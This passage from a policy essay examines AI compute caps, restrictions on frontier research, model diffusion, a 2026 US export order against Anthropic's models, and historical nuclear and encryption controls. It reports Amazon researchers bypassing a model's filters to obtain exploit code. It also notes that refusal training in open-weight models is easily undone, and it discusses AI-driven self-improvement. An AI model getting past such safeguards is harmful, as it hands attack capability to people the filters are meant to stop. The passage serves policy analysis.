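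The timing of the change also has a plausible explanation that does not require faster research. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and that Greg Brockman described its model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, OpenAI applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and then ran several larger training runs in quick succession. This fits Mowshowitz's observation that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He adds that the test set is small and that the figures may not be adjusted for OpenAI's change in how it divides text into tokens.

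Loss and capability do not move together either. Epoch's capability index stayed on trend when the loss departed from its trend. To explain this gap, METR hypothesized on December 5 that models differ in how well they use a long output, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, although AI had taken over some parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. A month later, the new head of Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's recent gains to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, according to DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026).

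Even if Google's October finding still holds, it does not help a fixed cap much. The formula already assumes a steady rate of progress. If the halving time is 8 months, a model that needs 23 times the capped amount of compute today could be trained within the cap in three years. If progress accelerated, the cap would weaken even faster.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found acceleration at the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

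That figure covers everything that makes models better, including more chips. But if efficiency alone sped up by as much, a halving time of 8 months would fall to 4, and the multiplier after three years would rise from 23 to 512. The low end of METR's range would give 58 and the high end about 12,000. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, cautions that progress might be much slower if training runs could not grow, since some new methods work only at new scales. Davidson acknowledges that METR found no bottleneck ahead, which is some evidence against this, but METR was studying a company that could increase the size of its training runs.

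### Lowering the cap

An agency could respond by lowering the cap as methods improve. To keep its original effect after three years, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 2.1 × 10²³ if the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 16 months, to 4.4 × 10²² if it halves every 8 months, and to 2 × 10²¹ if it halves every 4 months. The middle figure would forbid a training run the size of the one for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

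Existing laws face pressure to raise their compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the computation used for leading models has doubled about every six months, and that one group of researchers recommends raising the threshold to 10²⁶. Raising it makes sense for a law meant to single out the few largest developers, because more companies cross a fixed threshold each year. But a treaty meant to keep a certain capability out of reach needs to lower its threshold as algorithms improve. Negotiators who borrow a threshold from existing law may therefore also adopt the habit of raising it.

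The agency would also have to know how fast algorithms are improving. The MIRI draft would give it some evidence by requiring developers to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and hand over their code, and by letting the agency test the resulting models. But the agency would learn only about methods used in declared runs. If it assumed that the compute needed for a given capability halved every 16 months, when it actually halved every 8, its lowered cap would be almost five times too high after three years.

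The larger difficulty is that a falling compute cap soon covers runs that ordinary computers can do. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, partly because they are too slow for an illegal run. At full speed, 16 H100s need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After three years of algorithmic progress, they could achieve the same result in 32 days if the compute needed halves every 8 months, or in 34 hours if it halves every 4 months. Real runs take longer because chips seldom work at full speed, but the ratios between these times stay the same.

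To restore the two years, the agency would also have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters. With a halving time of 8 months, the limit would fall from 16 H100s to 0.7, so anyone with a single H100 would have to declare it. With a halving time of 4 months, it would fall to a thirty-second of an H100, which is less than many gaming graphics cards provide. Police and customs officers can track a few thousand data centres, but not every gaming computer. These figures use the full measured rate. The dependence on scale should give small clusters some extra time, but nobody has measured how much.

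Laboratories could also use a long pause to find better ways to train models. Lorica highlights this objection, one of several that Kaplan raises to a limit on pre-training. If governments later raised the cap, developers could apply several years of improvements at once, much as OpenAI may have done in early 2026.

### Restricting research

Article VIII of the MIRI draft therefore also restricts research that produces better methods. Its definition of the methods used to create leading models covers model designs, training algorithms, data preparation and generation, and ways of dividing work among chips. The emergency procedure for changing the FLOP limits can also be used to change which research is restricted. Governments have tried to control dangerous knowledge before, most thoroughly with nuclear weapon designs.

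In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher, who also led the work on MIRI's agreement, lists 28 ways governments might check that others were obeying such a ban, but leaves open exactly which research a treaty would forbid. This omission matters because a statistician who finds a faster way to train weather models may also have found a faster way to train chatbots.

A ban could slow progress a great deal even if some people broke it. Scher guesses that effort on leading AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. If progress slowed in proportion, even a fall to 10% would stretch a halving time of 8 months to 80, and three years would multiply the cap by only 1.4. Progress would probably slow less than that, since those who carried on would try the most promising ideas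 first. If its speed fell with the square root of effort, the halving time would be 25 months and the multiplier 2.7. Both multipliers are far below the 23 that results from an 8-month halving time. However, Scher calls the guess speculative, and a government running a secret project might not cut its effort at all.

Such a project is hard to find because it is small. In an earlier study that Scher relies on, Barnett found that around half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than 8 H100-equivalents of computing capacity to develop, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world, and the MIRI draft would not require owners to declare them. But developers usually need bigger experiments to learn whether an idea still works at scale, and those are easier to detect.

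### What inspectors could check

Verification is most promising at companies that admit they have relevant skills and accept monitoring. Scher suggests that an AI system could scan a company's code and experiment logs and report to inspectors only whether it had found something like a new training algorithm, to protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to be sure that the system reviewed all the code and nobody could fool it. Human auditors could also work on site full time, as inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Signed statements from several employees would be cheaper, but Scher expects them to be ineffective against a highly competent violator.

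Research on better chips would be easier to check than research on better algorithms. Only a few companies supply the design software or can manufacture advanced chips, and inspectors could examine a finished chip to see whether its performance had improved.

Inspectors could review the training code on monitored clusters and allow only known or irrelevant methods. Someone who finds a better method on a small secret cluster will want to use it in a large run, but almost all large clusters are monitored under the treaty, so the review would keep the violator from using it there. This would not stop the research or a run on hidden chips.

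Monitoring chip activity alone is less useful. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the training. Recognising training is also not enough, because a forbidden experiment can look the same as a permitted run that uses an older method.

Improvements in data may be the hardest to police on monitored chips. Inspectors would first have to confirm which data a company had used, and the methods still need research. They would then have to decide whether a cleaner or better-chosen collection of text counted as a forbidden improvement. In Patel and Han's experiments, better data contributed over three times as much as better model recipes, so a ban that worked only on algorithms could miss the larger part of the gain, at least for small models.

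Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the most promising means of detecting secret projects. A treaty could offer informants money and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. Inspectors could also interview researchers and search suspicious sites at short notice, although no party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used its similar right to request a challenge inspection. Scher sees a major risk that governments could use all these powers to harass critics or suppress legitimate science.

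Whistleblowers are useful because research currently needs people. Probably only tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable models, so a secret project would have to recruit from a fairly small group, and any recruit might talk. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of the research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Once they can do all of it, a secret project will need chips but hardly any experts, and there may be nobody to interview or to apply for asylum.

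To delay that point, a treaty could forbid the training of models that are good at AI research. Scher suggests, for example, limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring the model to score below a set level on tests of research skill. But testers cannot yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that models with considerable research skill already exist. A secret project could use one if it obtained the weights, and Scher doubts that companies could protect them from a well-resourced state.

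## How models spread, and a 2026 attempt to control them as exports

A secret project might be able to get a leading model without stealing one. Some developers publish their models' weights, and a project can also train its own model on another model's answers. In June 2026 the United States tried to stop two models from spreading by treating access to them as an export, although no customer had received their weights.

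### Release, theft and distillation

Publishing a model's weights makes the complete model available to everyone at once. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model has about 3 trillion weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At one byte per weight, someone with a 1-gigabit-per-second connection can download the model in less than seven hours, but needs the memory of 38 H100s to run it.

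Nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor how people use the model, ban users, fix weaknesses in its safeguards and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes these options as permanently lost once the weights are public. Publication also has benefits. Users can run the model without sending their data to its developer, who cannot later change or withdraw it, and researchers can study the weights directly.

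*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that, as a precaution, Moonshot had already measured and deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, and AISI notes that users can often easily undo training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

Theft gives the same file to one recipient, who has good reason to keep it secret. The thief needs a break-in or a disloyal employee to get the file, and then chips to run the model. Recovering a stolen drive would not rule out other copies. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and filters, because these are separate programs on the developer's servers. But the thief gets only one version of the model, and that version loses its advantage as developers train better ones.

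Distillation reproduces only some of a model's abilities, without transferring its weights. A copyist sends the model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. This takes money for the queries, a reasonably good model to start from and chips for the training. The original developer can interrupt the process by closing the copyist's accounts, but it cannot recall answers it has already sent.

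A million of those answers, at 1,000 tokens each and roughly four bytes per token, take up only 4 gigabytes. Under the 1-megabit-per-second limit on outgoing data, sending them would take about nine hours, compared with 93 days for a one-terabyte model. Even if a data centre protects the weights well, customers can therefore still copy much of what the model can do, unless the company learns to detect them.

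### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models have stayed fairly close behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by taking an open-weight model's score on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and finding the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

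Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and its lag grew by a day for each day that passed without a better open-weight release. Raschka counts only models that the public can use. If Anthropic had used Fable 5.1 internally for two months before releasing it, Moonshot's actual lag would have been five months.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of hacking skill. In October 2026, the top open-weight model on the index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

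AISI had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, soon after its release in June. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. In 2025 AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months, so open-weight developers seem to have caught up somewhat.

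The measured lag of open-weight models depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open-weight models four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. One possible reason is that some open-weight developers tune their models more closely to the public tests. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index in the first part of 2026. That lag amounted to 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

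These figures measure how long closed models stayed ahead on particular tests. They are not forecasts, and they do not show whether open-weight developers caught up through distillation, their own research or more computing power. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that the lag it measured does not predict whether open-weight models will match those jumps.

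A model that is half a year behind can still be used to do harm. When a browser maker publishes a security fix, attackers can study it before users receive the update. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Epoch researchers found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

### The distillation accusations

American companies and officials attribute part of Chinese developers' progress to distillation. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Anthropic has repeatedly warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extracted abilities from its models by systematically querying them.

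The accusations intensified in the autumn of 2026. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, lists moves by the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, a new complaint from Anthropic, and OpenAI's first public report on its action against distillation. For about two months after Anthropic and others strengthened their defences, Chinese developers released little that attracted attention. Some critics concluded that the open-weight models had advanced through distillation all along.

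Moonshot had already denied this for Kimi K3, which it released in July, and attributed the model's jump in performance mainly to original changes in its architecture. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved on K3 even though the American companies had by then made distillation harder, and calls this a counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation.

It is a fair answer to that extreme claim, but it does not rule out a milder one, because a developer can invent a new architecture and still train the model partly on a rival's answers. Also, K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training, so Moonshot could in principle have used answers collected before the defences improved. An outsider would need to see Moonshot's training data to settle the matter.

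### From the diffusion rule to the June order

American export law has long covered software and technical data as well as goods, and in the 1990s the government used it to restrict exports of encryption code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, first applied them to model weights in January 2025. Its interim rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), took effect on January 13 and also tightened controls on AI chips.

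The new control applied only to what Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025) calls "certain closed" weights, those of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less capable than the best published one, so control of a closed model would end once a more capable model was published.

Companies had until May 15 to comply, but on May 13, four months into Donald Trump's second term, BIS announced it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS also told its officers not to enforce the rule, so the control on weights never operated in practice.

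Thirteen months later the same department went much further. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public, with strong filters against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive work, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

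At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the main sentence, which required Anthropic to get a licence to export either model to any destination or transfer it to any "foreign person" anywhere. This included foreign employees in Anthropic's American offices. Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

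The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's filters. With their method, the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, spoke of the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor. It later reported that less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws in its tests.

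The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time allowed for compliance at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, objected that a narrow weakness should not be grounds for recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people.

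On June 26 Lutnick dropped Mythos 5's licence requirement for organisations on an approved list, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and on July 1 Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon method in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and quick reports of serious weaknesses.

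### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company privately, without public consultation, that it needs a licence. BIS has sent many such letters about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* therefore treats the tool as familiar but calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

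An export normally leaves the country, but under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has also exported it. Lawyers disagreed about whether a person who types a prompt and reads the reply has received controlled technology or source code. Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control.

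| Possible export | What an ordinary user receives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | No weights at all | A control would affect foreign employees but hardly any users |
| Dangerous answers, such as attack code | Text that may be "technology" in the legal sense | The order covered every answer, including harmless ones |
| Access to the running model | The ability to ask it questions | BIS had not treated remote use of software as an export |

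Lutnick's letter best fits the reading that remote access to a model counts as an export, but BIS's own guidance suggests that it does not. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which a company that lets foreigners use its software remotely exports nothing, provided it does not hand over technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

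The Harvard Law Review essay reaches a similar conclusion from the word "release". In 2016 BIS explained that briefly looking at an item, or merely being able to access it, does not necessarily release the technology. Under that explanation, the foreigner has to learn something about the technology itself, but someone who uses Fable 5 sees only its answers.

According to the essay, the government would probably point to distillation, in which a rival uses a model's answers to rebuild much of the model. If a rival can do this with enough answers, selling them is a slow way of handing over the model. Some officials may have had this concern. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that they feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. The report had a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised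 the issue.

The essay counters this by comparing a model's answers with object code, the form in which customers usually receive a program. A computer can run object code, but people can hardly read it. With much work, a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. It would be odd if the possibility of reconstruction mattered for answers but not for programs.

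This is a good argument about the existing rule, but it does not remove the worry behind the order. A rebuilt copy of a leading model could be worth far more to a rival government than the source code of an ordinary program. However, distillation takes a very large number of answers, and the order forbade providing even one. Limits on bulk use would have addressed distillation more directly, though they would also have had to cover American customers, since an American company can pass answers on to a foreign one.

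The order had other legal weaknesses. The regulation that Lutnick cited deals with military intelligence in specified countries, but the order applied equally to a programmer in Canada. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with Canadian employees, asked a federal court to annul the order, and Lutnick lifted the controls a week later.

In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked whether the department had completed the consultation the law requires before it controls an emerging technology, and whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same abilities as the restricted ones. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other agencies had not conducted a review and that none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026).

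There is much less doubt about weights. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that a company probably does release technology when it gives a foreigner access to them, because weights and architecture together make up the whole working model. However, the export regulations generally exempt published software and technology, so a company might need a licence to send its weights to one customer in Canada but not to post them publicly on the internet. The exemption protects free speech and open research, but anyone mainly concerned with how far a model spreads would want stricter rules for publication than for a single transfer.

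### What a government can switch off

The June order worked, at least in the sense that a letter took two models out of use worldwide within hours. The government needed no inspectors or list of copies because one company held the weights and was subject to American law. As long as that is true of a hosted model, it is in some ways easier to control than a stock of chemical weapons. The government could also reverse the decision, which matters when officials have to act on disputed evidence.

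If Anthropic had instead published Fable 5's weights on June 9, people would have had three days to download them before Lutnick's letter arrived. The order could have stopped Anthropic from distributing more copies, but those already downloaded would have kept working.

Lutnick also could not have shut down a Chinese model this way. Raschka's figures imply that Kimi K3.1 Pro has a higher general score than Fable 5. So by November 4, less than five months after Fable 5's release, anyone could download a model that was better overall than one the United States had briefly withheld from every foreigner. Kimi may still be weaker at hacking, which was the government's concern, especially since Moonshot had reduced its ability to write exploits.

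A six-month delay can be useful, so Uren (2026) goes too far in arguing, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that this kind of progress makes limits on closed models pointless. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which people who defend computer systems can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without filters. But the June order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders for two weeks, and Axios reports that the loss weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. To use the delay well, a government must be able to cut off some users while preserving access for others, which Anthropic could not do at 90 minutes' notice.

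It also needs a rule for deciding which models to restrict, and Hoefer contrasts two. Under the first, officials would restrict a model only if it adds substantially to what an adversary can already get elsewhere. This keeps controls rare, but officials have to know what every other model can do. Under the second, they would restrict any model with a sensitive ability, which is simpler to administer but might cover nearly every leading model. Hoefer sees a serious case for the broader rule because "you can't un-export a capability," so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

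The 2025 diffusion rule was closer to the narrower approach, since it exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open-weight model. Under such an exemption, controls on a closed model can last only until a better open-weight model is published. If officials had used Raschka's index to compare models, Fable 5 would have become exempt on the day Moonshot published its own model's weights.

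A treaty would need separate clauses for access to hosted models and for weights. Miotti's draft bans the transfer of AI systems above its threshold, and the American dispute suggests that its parties would soon argue over whether answering a prompt from another country counts as a transfer. For hosted models, a treaty could require providers to verify their users' identities and show that they can suspend access quickly. For weights, it would have to apply before publication. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing new models so far covers certain closed models, which their developers can still withdraw, but leaves out open ones.

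## Earlier controls on designs, encryption code and microbes

Governments tried to control things that people can copy long before large AI models existed. A state that wants a nuclear bomb needs a design as well as plutonium, so nuclear controls have always covered information too. American law once treated encryption software as a weapon, and an international treaty bans biological weapons, whose active ingredient can reproduce. The results of these controls differed greatly, depending largely on what else someone with a copy needed to do harm.

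### Nuclear secrets

In 1946 American officials were working on two approaches to controlling the bomb. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, the State Department plan behind the Baruch Plan, proposed international control of nuclear materials. *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on the nuclear secrecy blog Restricted Data, stresses that the plan was explicitly about physical control of materials and not about secrecy. Meanwhile, a Senate committee added a severe secrecy provision to the bill on domestic nuclear power and weapons that became the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

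The act created a category called "restricted data". It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using that material to generate power, except what the new Atomic Energy Commission chose to release. This information was secret from the moment it existed, without the usual decision by an official to classify it, even if a private physicist worked it out at home. Lawyers therefore call it "born secret". Anyone who disclosed it intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty. According to *Security Classification of Information*, the act continued the rigid controls of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

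Besides imposing secrecy, the act made the commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country and of almost every plant that could produce enough of it for a bomb. The commission could distribute material for research or medicine, but never enough for an applicant to build a bomb.

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin, tested the secrecy rule by planning to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said the information was already public. The government replied that much of it was not, and that even public facts could become secret when an author combined them.

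In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin blocked publication of an article about the hydrogen bomb, although he doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, explaining that a builder also needs advanced industry and a team of skilled scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the bomb sooner. He also reasoned that a later court could correct a mistake about press freedom, unlike a mistake that led to nuclear war.

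The injunction lasted about six months. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory sent a senator a letter listing published sources that revealed the secret (Parker 2009, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*). The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. After another newspaper published a letter in which Charles Hansen, a private citizen, explained the design, the government dropped its case. Morland's article appeared that November.

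Warren was probably right about the need for industry. Five countries had hydrogen bombs in 1979, and since then only India and North Korea have claimed to have tested one. Many experts doubt India's claim. The small number shows that a country needs much more than the design to build a hydrogen bomb. Publishing the design may still have been harmful, since the NPT and military alliances also helped keep the number low by discouraging countries from trying.

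### Centrifuge designs and the Khan network

Countries that export nuclear equipment also try to control the knowledge that goes with it. After India's 1974 nuclear test, several of them formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had 48 member governments by 2016. Under the group's guidelines, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), members should scrutinize technology and software as closely as the related equipment, as far as national law allows. The guidelines exempt public-domain information and basic scientific research.

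Under the guidelines, suppliers of enrichment plants should avoid handing over design and manufacturing knowledge where practicable. They should also seek terms that let the buyer operate the plant but not build another. Similarly, a customer can use a hosted AI model without receiving its weights.

These controls came too late for one important set of designs. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of a European uranium enrichment company and took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* describes how Khan's smuggling network first supplied Pakistan's weapons programme and later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

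Libya was the network's most ambitious customer. It ordered 10,000 advanced P2 centrifuges, enough to enrich uranium for about ten bombs a year. Each machine has roughly 100 different components, so the order required about a million parts. Workshops in Malaysia, Turkey, South Africa and elsewhere made or assembled them, and the network also had to supply hundreds of tonnes of aluminium.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) shows that Libya achieved little with the information it bought. Khan first offered centrifuge technology in 1984, but a Libyan official judged it too demanding for the country's industry. Libya bought information on a simpler centrifuge around 1990 and received 20 assembled machines in 1997, but did not successfully test one until 2000. Large shipments of parts for a more advanced model began in December 2002 but included no rotating parts,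 which are the hardest to make. A South African company had tried and failed to produce the steel rotors.

Libya also received documents on how to design and manufacture a nuclear weapon. The IAEA concluded that Libya could not design or make the components and found no sign that it had tried. In October 2003 investigators seized centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya, and two months later Libya gave up its weapons programme.

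The physical requirements slowed the network's customers but did not always stop them. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that Libya could have assembled the plant in another four or five years if nobody had exposed the network. Iran, which had more engineers and industry, received help from Khan in 1987 and announced in 2006 that it had enriched uranium. Governments also got no prompt warning from the shipments, since Khan traded for more than two decades before his arrest in 2004.

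Governments could not recover the designs either. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information was electronic, including information on weapon design. In 2007 Swiss officials shredded files that police had seized from a family of engineers in the network, but copies later turned up in the federal prosecutors' archive.

### Encryption code as a weapon

Encryption turns a message into text that only someone with the right key can read. In the early 1990s the United States put most encryption software on its Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles, because foreign armies and terrorists could use it to hide messages from American intelligence. Exporting it required a licence, but companies could fairly easily get permission to export products with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, but in 1995 a French researcher with access to about 120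 workstations found one such key in eight days.

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that offered strong encryption. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Federal investigators examined for three years whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, then closed the case in 1996 without charges. Prosecuting him could not have retrieved the copies already abroad.

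The rules also allowed someone to export a book containing encryption source code without a licence, but required a licence for the same text on a floppy disk. In 1997 volunteers in Europe used this exemption, scanning several thousand printed pages of PGP code to recreate a newer version of the program. The government had reserved the right to restrict printed code that people could easily scan, but had not clearly done so.

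Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court. American regulations controlled encryption but not the hash functions that programmers use to identify files. Bernstein wrote a program, less than four printed pages long, that turned a hash function into an encryption method. This showed how easily a programmer could turn an uncontrolled item into a controlled one by adding a little code. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export the program, its instructions and even an academic paper about it. It later withdrew its objection to the paper.

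In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority held that source code is a form of speech because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another. It considered the licensing system an unconstitutional restriction on that speech because officials could refuse a licence for almost any reason and delay a decision indefinitely, and rejected applicants could not go to court.

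That decision is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, and in 2003 a judge found that Bernstein lacked standing to challenge the new ones.

The opinion also would not clearly protect model weights. The judges expressed no view on object code, and a list of weights is even harder for people to read. They noted that courts might allow a restraint on publication to prevent direct and immediate damage to national security, and cited the *Progressive* case. The government had not made that argument about Bernstein's program, but it might make it about a very dangerous model.

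### Why the encryption controls gave way

The government relaxed the rules in stages. In December 1996 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) moved commercial encryption to the list of civilian goods with military uses. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way for the government to obtain keys. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

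In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed exports of any encryption product to companies, individuals and other non-government users abroad, and of retail products to governments as well. Some controls remained, including reviews of new products. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2002) still required a 30-day review before companies could export strong mass-market products without a licence.

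Copying explains only part of the retreat from export controls on encryption. It defeated the controls on PGP, which anyone could download, but large companies still had to obey the law. Netscape, for example, gave foreign users a weaker version of its web browser. American companies spent years lobbying against the controls, which they would have had little reason to do if copying alone had made the rules useless.

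The government came under more pressure because online shops and banks needed strong encryption and American companies feared losing customers to foreign competitors. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. The controls therefore kept many American products out of foreign markets, while a foreign government that wanted strong encryption could still get it. An essay from CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, quotes a criticism that the controls also made innocent internet users abroad less secure.

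The free-speech cases added legal risk, especially for controls on published source code. But the controls were first relaxed more than two years before the appeals court's decision, so the courts cannot have been the only cause of the relaxation. A multilateral treaty could reduce foreign supply if enough producing countries joined, and governments could choose to accept the commercial losses. Neither step would help retrieve a file that someone had already published.

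### Microbes and the treaty that bans a purpose

In the *Progressive* case, the Federation of American Scientists warned the court that similar disputes might arise over recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different sources. By then most major powers had agreed to ban biological weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975.

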